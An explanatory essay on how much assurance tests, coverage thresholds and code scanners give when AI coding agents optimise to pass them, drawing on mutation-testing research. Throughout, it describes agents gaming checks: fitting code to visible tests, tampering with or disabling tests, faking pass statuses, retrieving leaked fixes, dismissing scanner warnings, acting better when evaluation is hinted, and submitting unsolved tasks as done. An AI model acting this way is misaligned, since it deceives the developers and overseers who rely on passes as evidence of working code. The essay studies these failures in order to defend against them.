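# How much assurance automated tests and code scanners give when AI agents optimise to pass them

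## What a test or scanner gate checks

Software teams rarely read every line of code before accepting it. They rely on automated checks that run the new code on sample inputs, measure how much of the code those runs reached, or search its text for known mistakes. A gate is a check that code must pass before a team accepts it or merges it into the main version of the software. When an AI model in training writes the code, the gate can also determine whether the model earns a reward. Engineers built these gates to catch human mistakes, but much of the code that gates now check comes from coding agents, which are language models that read, write and run code over many steps with little supervision. These agents can work directly towards passing the gate.

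Gates of this kind are standard practice. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software*, which Black, Guttman and Okun (2021) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists eleven techniques, including automated tests and code scanning. They call these a minimum that developers should already have been meeting. Automation lets a team repeat the same checks on every change.

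### One change, from edit to merge

Suppose a team asks an agent for a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, and the agent writes this:

```
def smaller(a, b):
    if abs(a) < abs(b):
        return a
    return b
```

The `abs` call strips the minus sign from a number, so the function compares distances from zero. It correctly returns 2 for 2 and 5, but it returns 3 for −7 and 3, when the right answer is −7.

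The change first goes through the test suite, a set of programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check the results. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, divides a test into an input, the program, the output, and the oracle, which decides whether the output is right. Suppose the suite has one test. Its input is the pair 2 and 5, the output is 2, and the oracle is an assertion, a line that makes the test fail unless the result equals 2. The test passes, which shows only that the function handles that pair correctly.

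Testing more pairs would help, but no suite can cover them all. There are about 18 billion billion possible pairs of 32-bit integers, and a machine testing a billion pairs per second would need almost 600 years. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra concluded in *Structured programming* that testing can show that bugs are present, but never that they are absent. Someone has to choose which inputs to run, and the team learns little about the rest.

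An oracle depends on somebody knowing the right answer. For 2 and 5 it is obviously 2, but for many real programs nobody knows the right output in advance, which researchers call the oracle problem. Mughal and Bilal argue that any oracle should be judged by what one could cite to defend its verdict. This might be a written specification, an independently written second program, a person's judgement, or merely the existing code. The existing code is poor evidence of what the output should be. If the agent runs its own function on −7 and 3, sees 3, and writes a test that expects 3, that test passes. It will catch a later change in the function's behaviour but not the fault already there. Just over half of the studies in the review describe oracles that use no specification, though the review did not measure how often such oracles are wrong.

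A gate can also set a coverage threshold. Coverage is the share of lines or branches that a test suite executes, whether or not it checks their results. In June 2026 GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, introduced a rule that blocks a change when coverage falls below a minimum or drops too far, and described it as a "quality gate" (GitHub, 2026). Black and colleagues recommend that tests execute at least 80% of a program's statements. The single test on 2 and 5 executes the comparison and `return a`, which are two of the three statements in the body of `smaller`. Its coverage is therefore 67%, and an 80% rule applied to this function would block the change.

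The agent then adds a second test, which calls the function on −7 and 3 and does nothing with the answer. This brings coverage to 100%. The function returns the wrong answer, but the test passes because it has no oracle and nothing crashed. A more conscientious agent would have tested 5 and 2 and asserted that the answer is 2. That test would also bring coverage to 100%, with a real check on every line, but it would still miss the fault.

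This is why Black and colleagues treat low coverage as a sign of inadequate testing but write that very high coverage "guarantees little". Statement coverage is also the weakest measure in wide use. Stricter measures include the mutation score, which is the share of small, deliberately planted faults that make at least one test fail.

The third gate is a scanner, a static analysis tool that looks for likely faults in code without running it. GitHub's is CodeQL. A scanner does not depend on chosen inputs, so it can add assurance about behaviour that the test cases don't cover. Black and colleagues report that scanners find faults such as buffer overflows (writing past the end of a block of memory) and SQL injection (user input that a database mistakes for a command), but that other faults are hard to detect this way, including those in authentication, access control and the use of cryptography.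 Almost every tool gives some false warnings, and a scanner usually cannot determine whether a weakness is exploitable in the program it scans.

A scanner has no obvious reason to flag `smaller`, because comparing absolute values is legal, safe and often what a programmer wants. The code is wrong only because it doesn't do what the team requested, and the scanner doesn't have that request. Better engineering can narrow the gap between code and intent but cannot close it in general. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour, so any scanner that always returns a verdict will sometimes miss a fault or raise a false alarm.

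The team also decides how severe a finding must be to block a merge. GitHub's *Setting code quality thresholds for pull requests* describes settings that let an owner block changes with unresolved errors only, with errors or warnings, or with minor notes as well.

Under the rules in GitHub's *About protected branches*, a change can merge once each required check has the status successful, skipped or neutral. The merge rule therefore depends on a status that another program reported, not on the code itself. Anyone with write access to the project can set that status, unless the team has tied the check to one particular app. A successful status can also be accurate even though no tests ran. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a monograph on running such agents in large organisations, Jarmak (2026) points out that a test runner can exit with a success code after finding no tests to run,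 and advises teams to check for the expected number of tests as well.

So `smaller` merges with three passes to its name, and it is wrong for a great many pairs that include a negative number.

### Why a pass is evidence and not proof

The team still knows more than it did before. Its alternative was to take the agent's word, and that can be worth very little. Jarmak cites an analysis by Mehta of 1,750 agent runs on 50 tasks, in which one model submitted an answer every single time and had solved the task, by an outside check, in 44% of cases. (This was one author's analysis of four models, so the figure is an example and no general rate.)

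How much the team learns from a pass depends on the gate's miss rate, which is the chance that faulty code passes, and on how likely the code was to be correct before the gate ran. For example, a gate might accept all correct code and miss one faulty change in five. If 90 of 100 changes are correct, 92 will pass and 2 of those will be faulty, or about one in fifty. If only 50 are correct, 60 will pass and 10 of those will be faulty, or one in six. Jarmak advises treating a passing patch as "a hypothesis about correctness" that has survived the tests run so far.

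A gate's miss rate depends on which faults turn up. A suite that tests `smaller` only on pairs of different positive numbers will catch a reversed comparison but never a mistake in handling minus signs. If a team measures the miss rate on errors its own programmers tend to make, the result applies only to those errors. The rate can be different for an author who has different habits or is trying to get through the gate.

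### How agents come to aim at the gate

Coding agents acquire that aim partly in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scorer gives the attempt a number, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For code, the scorer is often a test suite. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of the field, also lists compilation, coverage and other analysis tools as sources of reward, so every kind of gate that `smaller` went through can also be a training target.

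In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) regard executable tests as reliable supervision but object that the reward is all or nothing. An agent that debugged carefully gets the same score as one that passed by luck.

*CodeMidas* (2026) uses a common method called GRPO to train agents that are judged only by machine-written tests. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of the others. Suppose the agent makes four attempts at `smaller`. One is correct, one compares absolute values, one stores the answers to the tested pairs and returns those, and one crashes. If the tests contain only positive numbers, the first three attempts earn the full reward and the crash earns nothing. Training then moves the model away from crashing and equally towards the other three attempts, even though two of them are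 wrong.

The tests used to train coding agents may well have gaps. According to *SWE-RM* (2025), which proposes a way to score code without running it, most training data for these agents comes from automated pipelines whose unit tests nobody has checked for quality, so the reward based on them can be wrong.

Coding agents also work towards passing tests when they are in use. OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had trained codex-1, the model behind the first version of its Codex agent, by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, and that the model runs tests repeatedly until they pass. GitHub's Copilot coding agent runs the project's tests and its linter (a light scanner for style and common slips), then CodeQL and several other checks, and tries to fix whatever they flag before it asks a person for review (*Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools*, 2026). GitHub also extended the security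 scans to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex when they work on its platform (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026).

Revising code after a failed check is mostly useful, since a failing test often leads the agent to find and fix a real fault. But the agent stops once the code passes, and each further attempt is another chance for a faulty version to pass.

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In machine learning, getting a high score in a way the scorer did not intend is called reward hacking or specification gaming. NIST reported in late 2025 that developers had begun to run into it as they turned to reinforcement learning for complex software tasks. Jarmak cautions against using the law to predict when a measure will fail. An agent has a limited budget for trying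 things and only the permissions its operators grant. Those limits may keep test scores in line with real quality in practice, so the size of any gap has to be measured.

### Four ways a gate fails

A faulty change can pass a gate in several ways, and a fix for one may not prevent another. For example, if no test uses a negative number, locking the test files will not expose a bug that only negative numbers trigger. Adding a test for negative numbers could expose it, but only if the agent cannot switch that test off.

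The most common failure is that the gate doesn't check for the fault. No test runs the input that exposes it, or a test runs that input with no oracle to check the result, or the scanner has no rule for that mistake. The absolute-value version of `smaller` passes for this reason. This can happen when nobody is optimising to pass the gate, and human programmers have always shipped code with such faults.

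Test fitting exploits such gaps by producing code that works on the tested inputs but not on the task as specified, like the attempt that stored its answers. It is easiest with visible tests, which the agent can read or run while it works. Teams can look for it with held-out tests, which check the same specification but stay hidden from the agent. A miss rate measured on accidental faults is a poor guide to how often tests miss fitted code, because accidental faults fall inside or outside the tested inputs by chance, while fitted code fails only on inputs that the visible tests don't cover.

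An agent can pass even well-written tests without solving the problem itself. It may tamper with the tests by changing them, disabling them or making them report a false pass, instead of fixing the code. Or it may find an existing solution in files, project history or online. NIST's account includes examples of both. The evaluation group METR observed models that modified tests or scoring code to raise their score. Users of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in real projects, found agents searching a project's version history for information about its later state.

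Tampering can let wrong code through, whereas a retrieved fix may be entirely correct, as Jarmak notes of leaked benchmark answers. But passing with a retrieved fix doesn't show that the agent could solve the problem itself. A team that only wants the bug gone may not mind, but a developer who uses the pass as a training reward or a measure of skill has been misled.

Finally, a gate can detect the fault and still let the code through. Black and colleagues advise teams to use their scanners' suppression features, because false and trivial warnings would otherwise bury the important ones, but these features can also suppress a true warning. A gate set to block only errors lets every warning through, a skipped check satisfies GitHub's merge rule, and administrators can turn off individual checks that Copilot's agent would otherwise run, for instance because a scan takes too long. An agent told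 to clear its findings can either repair the code or mark the warning as irrelevant, and a rule that counts only open warnings treats the two alike.

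## Four views on what a pass is worth

Nobody in this debate thinks a pass proves code correct. People disagree about which weakness does the most damage, and therefore about whether a team should focus on writing better tests, building a gate that an agent can't subvert, rebuilding the gate as agents improve, or working on the agents themselves.

### Stronger checks

Some researchers think a pass is worth little mainly because the tests are weak. Their remedy is to write stronger tests, which doesn't require knowing what the agent is trying to do. A test that runs `smaller` on −7 and 3 and expects −7 will reject the absolute-value version, whether the error was accidental or a deliberate attempt to pass.

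Mutation testing helps a team find missing tests. A tool makes many copies of a working program, puts one small fault in each, and runs the test suite on all of these "mutants". Suppose one mutant of a correct `smaller` function compares absolute values. That mutant passes a suite that checks only the pair 2 and 5, in both orders, which shows that the suite needs a pair with a negative number.

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward made the classic case for this method in 1978. They assumed that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, and argued that tests sensitive enough to catch every simple fault will also catch most complicated ones. If so, a high mutation score is evidence about real faults as well as planted ones. The assumption is somewhat less safe for coding agents, because a function that stores the answers to the tested pairs is not a nearly correct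 program.

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) uses mutation testing, which plants faults in a program and counts how many the tests catch, to evaluate test suites that agents write. A team re-implementing an old program can reuse its tests, but new software starts with only a written description, so agents developing it alone have to turn that description into tests as well as code. Even the best agent's suites caught only a little over half of the planted faults, and the researchers conclude that agents "can build software they cannot verify". They blame test design rather than unclear specifications. Most of the tests were valid, meaning that the reference program passed them, but the researchers warn that a large suite of valid tests looks thorough even when it would miss many violations of the specification.

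Formal proof takes this approach to its limit. Someone writes the specification in logic, and a program checks a proof that the code meets it for every possible input. (Rice's theorem doesn't forbid this, because the proof is about one particular program.) For `smaller`, the specification might require a result no larger than either input. A function that always returned the lowest possible integer would meet that requirement, so the specification also has to require that the result be one of the two inputs. A sound proof rules out code that violates the specification, so the remaining risk is that the specification doesn't match what the team wanted.

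### Secure design

Better test cases don't help if the agent can alter the result that the gate reports. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) start from this problem. They study benchmarks, the shared sets of tasks that developers use to compare agents, and argue that benchmarks "must be secure by design".

The researchers argue that agents tend to take the easiest route to a high score, whether that means solving the task or exploiting the scorer. This kind of reward hacking appears in leading models even when nobody has trained them on the benchmark. A designer who plans only for honest attempts will leave exploits open, and the researchers think most designers have not yet learned to consider an adversary. BenchJack, the automated auditor they built to attack benchmarks, got near-perfect scores on most of the benchmarks it attacked without solving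 a single task.

Security engineers would call the underlying mistake a misplaced trust boundary, the line between what an attacker might control and what the rest of the system relies on. The boundary is misplaced if the agent's code runs in the same environment as the tests and the gate accepts whatever comes out of that environment. Wang and colleagues want strong isolation from the beginning because they hold that a patch can't move the boundary later without designers undoing their original choice.

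They also explain why monitoring agents for cheating is not enough. A monitor can catch an agent only after it has cheated, it adds a cost to every run, and earlier research found such detectors unreliable. An audit can find the flaw that allows cheating before any agent exploits it.

All of this concerns benchmarks, but it also applies to a company's merge gate to the extent that an agent there can change the tests, the system that runs them, or the status the merge depends on.

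### A moving target

In *The Verification Horizon*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) of the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, argue that strengthening tests and sealing environments are not jobs a team can finish. They borrow the phrase "no silver bullet" from an essay by the software engineer Frederick Brooks.

The Qwen Team argues that every gate is a proxy for what somebody wants. People often can't state their full expectations until they see a counterexample, so any gate has gaps that its builders haven't noticed. Training then rewards whatever passes, including behaviour that passes because of those gaps. The longer and harder the training, the less a pass reflects what people meant. The team therefore regards reward hacking as "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective" rather than a bug that someone could patch.

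A gate can also become less useful without any cheating. Once nearly every attempt passes, the result no longer separates better work from worse. GRPO trains a model by comparing several attempts at the same task. If four attempts get the same reward, the comparison provides no training signal, even if only one of them is correct.

*The Verification Horizon* lists three properties that a gate would need to remain effective: it must be practical to run at the scale of training, faithful to what people want, and robust against an agent that is optimising to pass it. Unit tests scale well and are fairly robust, but they check only a small part of what people want. AI judges scale well and are more faithful, but a model can exploit them as it gets stronger. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there are far too few of them. The researchers conclude that no fixed reward stays effective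 as agents improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding their checks.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) give a related warning to teams that use agents on long projects. Because these agents write more code than anyone can review, oversight "collapses onto a single surface", the test suite, which the agents are also trying to pass. Deliberate exploits were rare in their experiments. Far more often, an agent built features that each passed their own visible test but failed when used together. Zhao and colleagues conclude that visible results alone are an unreliable sign of quality and that improving the test suite can't by itself eliminate the problem.

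But they do not go as far as the Qwen Team. Their complaint is about tests the agent can see, and they found that stronger models did better than weaker ones on held-out tests.

### Better-behaved agents

A flaw that only a deliberate exploit could trigger does no harm if no agent exploits it. The designer of a gate has to close every route around it, including those nobody has thought of, but an agent with no tendency to cheat won't use any of them. Its mistakes are also more like ordinary mistakes, so a miss rate that a team measured on ordinary faults better predicts how often the gate will miss them. If training could reliably produce such agents, an imperfect gate might be enough for most work.

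Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave includes an example in which a user asks Claude to edit code so that the tests don't fail. If Claude can't find a good general solution, it should tell the user rather than write code that treats the tested cases specially. Unless the user has said that passing the tests is the only goal, Claude should infer that the user probably wants working code.

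Some evidence suggests that training can affect how much models cheat. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills, it found no clear trend between cheating and capability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* therefore attributes much of the behaviour to how developers train each model, and calls training models not to cheat a "more fundamental fix" than trying to detect it. Recent results are also encouraging. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for hazards, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% of runs, and Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat.

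The strong version of this view goes further than Anthropic or AISI, neither of which concludes that an imperfect gate would be enough. Anthropic writes that AI training is "still far from perfect" and that people must be able to find and correct what goes wrong. Every model AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat, and AISI warns that removing the behaviour robustly may not be easy. A low cheating rate can also be partly due to the test itself. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour.

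Good dispositions would also leave some failures in place. The mismatched features in *SpecBench* arose largely with no intent to cheat.

### Where the views fit together

In practice, the people who hold these views borrow from one another. Egashira and colleagues, whose subject is weak tests, cut their agents off from the network to prevent cheating. The Qwen Team uses tests, filters out tasks whose tests don't match their instructions, removes leaked answers from the environment, and penalises agents in training for taking shortcuts. It considers sealing the environment useful but insufficient, since agents may find routes that nobody foresaw. NIST also combines two of these aims, saying that scoring functions must "capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming".

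A little arithmetic shows how the views fit. Of all the faulty changes that reach a gate, let *c* be the share in which the agent exploits a flaw in the gate, and *e* the chance that the exploit works. Let *m* be the miss rate for all other faulty changes. Then

overall miss rate = (1 − *c*) × *m* + *c* × *e*

Stronger tests lower *m*, secure design lowers *e*, and better training lowers *c*. The Qwen Team's argument implies that these numbers get worse as agents improve against a fixed gate, so measurements of this year's agents will go out of date.

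Suppose that *m* is 20%, that exploits always work, and that agents attempt one in 10% of faulty changes. The overall miss rate is then 28%. Tests strong enough to cut *m* to 5% would bring it down to 14.5%. Ending the exploits would bring it down only to 20%, if the same changes then had ordinary faults instead. But if agents exploit the gate in half of faulty changes, the overall rate starts at 60%. The stronger tests reduce it only to 52.5%, while ending the exploits again reduces it to 20%. (This treats exploits as beyond the reach of better test cases, which is fair for tampering but less so for test fitting.)

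So a team could accept all four arguments and still not know what to do first. That depends on the numbers.

### The questions that divide them

Priorities depend on how often ordinary faulty code passes when nobody is trying to game the checks. If typical test suites let through only a few percent of it, unintentional faults are a small problem and effort should go into preventing exploits. If they miss a large share, stronger checks should come first, even if agents never try to exploit them. Mutation scores alone can't settle this. Egashira and colleagues caution that the faults they planted may not match the mix in real software.

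Researchers should be able to measure the effect of optimisation. If the Qwen Team is right, further training will raise the share of attempts that pass the visible tests, while the share that pass held-out tests stalls or falls. If both shares rise together, a pass keeps most of its value. Jarmak's point about limited budgets and permissions gives some reason to expect them to rise together in ordinary use. The Qwen Team expects a fixed gate to become inadequate as agents get stronger, whereas Zhao and colleagues saw smaller gaps in stronger models. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the evidence as mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often.

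Estimates of how often agents cheat depend heavily on what counts as cheating. AISI counts attempts to do something outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not they work. Zhao and colleagues use "reward hacking" for any gap between visible and held-out results, which includes many failures that involve no cheating. For a merge gate, the useful comparison is how much faulty code gets through because of exploits and how much because of ordinary gaps in the tests. The case for stronger tests improves if exploits account for little of the total, but secure design and better training matter more if they account for most of it.

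Even a very low cheating rate would support reliance on training only if it held outside the tests used to measure it. It needs to be checked in cases where the agent has no sign that it is being evaluated, its honest attempts have failed, and a shortcut is available. Rogero cites research in which models that behaved well on standard tasks cheated on harder versions. If newer models stay honest in such conditions, a modest gate may be enough for a lot of work. Otherwise, a team will need a gate that holds against an agent trying to get round it.

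A narrower question is whether scanners catch faults that the tests miss. To find out, researchers would have to count the faults that pass the tests, that the scanner then flags, and that the agent repairs rather than dismisses. A high count would favour stronger checks, while a low one would mean that passing the scanner adds little assurance beyond passing the tests. Wang and colleagues offer a hint from their own audits of benchmarks, where scanners speed up the work but their fixed rules handle logic errors poorly.

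The last dispute is over whether a redesigned gate keeps working as agents get stronger. Wang and colleagues and the Qwen Team both compare their methods to generative adversarial networks, a technique that trains two models against each other. In BenchJack, Wang and colleagues' method, one agent attacks the benchmark and another repairs it, and the loop can stop when the attacker finds no more working exploits. The Qwen Team expects no such stopping point. To settle the question, researchers would have to test later, stronger agents on an unchanged, well-designed gate. If those agents still can't get faulty work through, secure design is a lasting fix. If each generation finds a new way round, teams will have to maintain the gate for as long as they use agents.

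## How often passing test suites miss faulty code

The miss rate for ordinary faults, *m* in the formula above, is hard to measure because a researcher has to know the total number of faulty changes, including those nobody noticed. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014) point out in *Coverage and Its Discontents* that anyone with a complete list of a program's faults wouldn't need to test it.

Researchers estimate how often test suites miss faults by planting faults in a working program and counting how many the tests catch, or by collecting old bugs that developers have since fixed and checking which tests would have exposed them. Planted faults are easy to produce in large numbers. Researchers have long disagreed about whether a suite that catches them also catches real bugs, and most of the evidence on miss rates comes from that debate.

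### Planting faults and counting them

Mutation testing, or mutation analysis, runs a test suite on many copies of a working program, called mutants, each with one small edit, such as changing `<` to `>`, replacing a constant with 0 or deleting a statement. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test could catch them, and someone has to exclude them before calculating the mutation score. Each remaining mutant either makes a test fail or survives.

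Here is a correct version of `smaller`:

```
def smaller(a, b):
    if a < b:
        return a
    return b
```

Suppose two test suites each call a function on 2 and 5, then on 5 and 2. The weak suite asserts that the first answer is 2 and doesn't check the second, while the strong suite asserts that both answers are 2. The tool makes four mutants of the function.

| Edit | What the mutant does | Weak suite | Strong suite |
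|---|---|---|---|
| `a < b` becomes `a > b` | returns the larger number | catches it | catches it |
| `a < b` becomes `False` | always returns `b` | catches it | catches it |
| `a < b` becomes `True` | always returns `a` | misses it | catches it |
| `a < b` becomes `a <= b` | same as the original | can't catch it | can't catch it |

The last mutant takes a different path only when the two numbers are equal, and then it doesn't matter which one it returns. That leaves three mutants that a test could catch. The weak suite scores 67% and the strong suite 100%. Both have 100% coverage because they differ only by one assertion, and coverage doesn't measure assertions.

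The harmless mutant is easy to spot in a function this short, but in general no procedure can identify all harmless mutants. Checking by hand is slow and error-prone, so researchers take shortcuts that change the score. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, assumed that any mutant a project's whole suite missed was harmless, which classified 35% of the mutants in one program as harmless. Researchers also disagree about whether to count mutants in lines that no test executes. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) reports one result as 26% with those mutants included and 41% without them. Mutation scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

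A mutation score covers only the kinds of fault that its tool is programmed to make. The strong suite has a perfect score only because the tool didn't insert `abs`. With the absolute-value version as a fourth catchable mutant, the suite would have scored 75%. But the usual tools mostly replace constants and operators, change branch conditions and delete statements.

Applying these results to real bugs relies on the coupling effect, the claim by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward that complex faults are coupled to simple ones, meaning that any test suite that detects all the simple faults also detects the complex ones. Groce and colleagues found the evidence for this effect "interesting but not completely compelling", and said the same of the evidence for the assumption that programmers write nearly correct programs.

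### What coverage predicts

Few teams compute mutation scores, but many look at coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes tested whether suites with higher coverage catch more faults, using five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines of code. They drew random subsets of 3, 10, 30 and so on tests from each program's own test suite, 1,000 of each size, for 31,000 suites in total. They measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it caught. Then they computed the Kendall correlation between the two, which is close to 1 when ranking the suites by either measure gives almost the same order.

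Across suites of all sizes, the correlation between statement coverage and mutants caught was between 0.81 and 0.95. Bigger suites cover more code and catch more mutants, so Inozemtseva and Holmes repeated the comparison among suites with the same number of tests. The correlation always fell, usually to a low or moderate level. For the office-document library Apache POI, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and coverage type. For the date library Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. Stricter types of coverage did no better, including one very similar to the type that US aviation rules require for the most critical aircraft software. The researchers concluded that coverage is useful for finding code that needs more tests, but that a fixed coverage target is unlikely to produce an effective suite.

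Rahul Gopinath took the other side of this debate. His 2014 study of 250 Java projects found that statement coverage strongly predicted how many mutants a suite caught, and that adding the suite's size didn't improve the prediction. He later argued against holding size constant as a co-author of Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. The essay *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage* gives the simplest version of the argument, which is that teams budget time for testing and almost nobody sets out to write exactly 100 tests. A team could double its suite by copying every test, gaining no coverage and catching nothing new, or improve one test so that it reaches more code and catches more faults without changing the suite's size.

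The essay also criticises a second mutation score that Inozemtseva and Holmes used alongside the plain one. This version counts only mutants in code that the suite executes. If tests caught every mutant they reached, every suite would score 100% on this measure whatever its coverage. The correlation with coverage would vanish, even though coverage would determine exactly how many mutants each suite caught. This objection seems right, and it is a good reason to disregard the lowest correlations on that measure. It doesn't refute the whole result, because the correlation also fell for the plain score, though by less.

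Groce and colleagues raised a different concern about the studies on both sides, which used mutants in place of real bugs. A mutation tool puts mutants in nearly every line, so each extra line that a suite executes gives it more mutants it could detect. Nobody has shown that real bugs are spread so evenly, and coverage may well predict the detection of real bugs less accurately than the detection of mutants.

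Groce and colleagues had data on real bugs from 192 randomly generated test suites for each of two versions of SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine in Mozilla's browser. Each suite came from 30 minutes of testing. Branch coverage had a modest correlation with the number of bugs found, 0.31 for one version and 0.36 for the other. But half of the suites came from an improved random tester, and when Groce and colleagues looked at each tester separately on each version, the correlation disappeared in three of the four cases. The overall correlation came mostly from the difference between the testers, so coverage was of little use for predicting which of two suites from the same tester would find more bugs.

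Tests with complete coverage can still miss a disastrous bug. The Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, the encryption library behind much of the web, let an attacker request more data than a message contained and receive whatever was next to it in memory, possibly including passwords and keys. Tests could run the faulty line any number of times without exposing the bug. Groce and colleagues doubted that mutation analysis would have helped, because none of the usual edits to the code seemed to produce a mutant that only a Heartbleed-detecting test would catch.

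### Code that runs but goes unchecked

A test suite can cover faulty code without detecting the fault, mainly because a test can run code without checking what it did. One simple way to measure how often this happens is to delete an entire method and see whether any test fails.

Teamscale's *What does Code Coverage Really Mean?* reports an experiment from Rainer Niedermayr's master's thesis on open-source projects. For each method that the tests executed, Niedermayr emptied the body and ran every test that used it. If the method had to return a number or text, he made it return a fixed value, and he usually tried two values in case one happened to be right. He left out trivial methods. He also left out most methods that return more complex objects, since an empty result would crash many tests without showing that they check anything.

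In projects with unit tests, which each exercise a small piece of code, the tests detected the deletion of a method's body for 82% to 98% of the methods they executed. Many of the methods where the tests missed the deletion were only debugging aids. In projects with system tests, which run a large part of an application at once, the detection rate varied much more and was 28.5% in the worst project. A gate with that suite would accept an empty body for about seven in ten of the methods its tests run.

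*A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018) calls a method "pseudo-tested" if a test suite runs it without checking any of its effects. In the paper's example, removing the body of the method `incrementVersion` would not make any test fail. The paper calls the other methods "required" rather than "tested", because a suite that checks one effect of a method may not check the rest.

Teamscale likewise treats the share of deletions that a suite detects as an upper limit on how often it will detect a real mistake. A suite that doesn't detect a missing method can't be relied on to detect a subtle error in it, but detecting the missing method guarantees very little. So for code that unit tests execute, a miss rate of 2% to 18% is roughly the best case.

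### Whether real bugs behave like planted ones

The most direct test of coupling used real bugs that developers had made. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, searched the histories of five open-source Java programs and found 1,179 changes that looked like bug fixes. They kept 357, each with a test that failed before the fix and passed after it, and each with a fix they could separate from any unrelated edits. They also made about 230,000 mutants of the repaired code.

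For each bug, the study compared two nearly identical test suites. One passed on the buggy program, and the other had a single test added or strengthened, which exposed the bug. If the bug was coupled to the mutants, the improved suite should also catch at least one mutant that the original suite had missed. It did so for 73% of the bugs.

The researchers examined the other 95 by hand. They thought better tools could handle 32 of them, for instance by swapping two arguments of the same type. For the remaining 63, or 17% of all the bugs, they saw no practical edit that would help. In 37 of these, the algorithm was wrong and the developer had to rework it. In another seven, the fix was to delete code that shouldn't have been there, as it would be for the absolute-value version of `smaller`. A few were numerical errors. One program tested `u * v == 0` to check whether either number was zero,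 but the computer can round the product of two tiny nonzero numbers down to zero, and the program then takes the wrong path.

In 258 of the 480 pairs of suites compared (some bugs had more than one exposing test), the test that exposed the bug ran no statements in the affected classes that the old suite hadn't already run, so a coverage report would not have shown that anything was missing. The mutation score rose in 59% of those cases, but the exposing tests caught only two extra mutants on average, which a developer could easily overlook in a long list of surviving mutants.

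The number of bugs that count as coupled depends on how strictly coupling is defined. In *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, Gay and Salahirad took 144 bugs from the same collection and made 32,002 mutants of the lines that the fixes had changed. They called a mutant strongly coupled only if it made exactly the same tests fail as the real bug did, for the same reasons. About half of the bugs had at least one strongly coupled mutant, and only a tenth of the mutants were strongly coupled.

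The 73% figure is not a catch rate either. Groce and colleagues noted that the study by Just and colleagues mainly shows that suites which catch more bugs also catch more mutants. A team that writes tests to catch mutants needs the reverse to be true, that suites which catch more mutants also catch more bugs, and that is much harder to show.

The same study directly measures how often suites miss real bugs, although that was not its aim. The researchers ran three automatic test generators on the repaired programs, then ran the resulting suites on the buggy versions. Of the 35,141 suites, 19.7% exposed the bug, and for 159 of the 357 bugs, no suite did.

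These bugs were a hard sample, since developers had already committed the code that contained them. One of the generators looks only for crashes, and its suites almost never exposed the bug. Other conditions favoured the generators. They worked from the corrected program, so the expected outputs they recorded were right, and they concentrated on the classes that contained the bug. EvoSuite, the most successful of the three, exposed the bug with 21.1% of its suites when set to maximise branch coverage and with 24.1% in its most demanding mutation setting.

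### The argument about size, again

*Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) extended the dispute over suite size to mutation scores. It used 231 of the same Java bugs and 68 bugs from four C programs. For each bug, the researchers drew thousands of random suites from the pool of available tests. The correlation between a suite's mutation score and whether it exposed the bug was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75, but it fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20 among suites of equal size.

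But the best-scoring tenth of suites at each size were clearly better at exposing bugs than random suites of that size. The difference was statistically significant for 138 of the 231 Java bugs and 59 of the 68 C bugs. Across those bugs, the average gain was 11 percentage points for Java and 46 for C.

Papadakis and colleagues explain the combination by looking at individual mutants. For half of the bugs, at least one mutant behaved almost exactly like the bug, meaning that nearly the same tests caught both. But only about 1% of all mutants were much like the bug in question. The rest raise or lower the score even though they are unrelated to the bug. The researchers conclude that mutants are useful for improving a test suite but are poor substitutes for real bugs when measuring how good the suite is.

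The 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues is unusual because its authors include Gopinath, Holmes and Just, who had been on different sides. They argue that drawing random suites of a fixed size is a flawed method, and that the low correlations are partly an effect of arithmetic. Take one bug in the Closure compiler. The pool for it held *N* = 6,068 tests, and *K* = 23 of them exposed the bug. If a researcher draws *n* tests at random, the chance of getting at least one of the 23 is

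*p* = 1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

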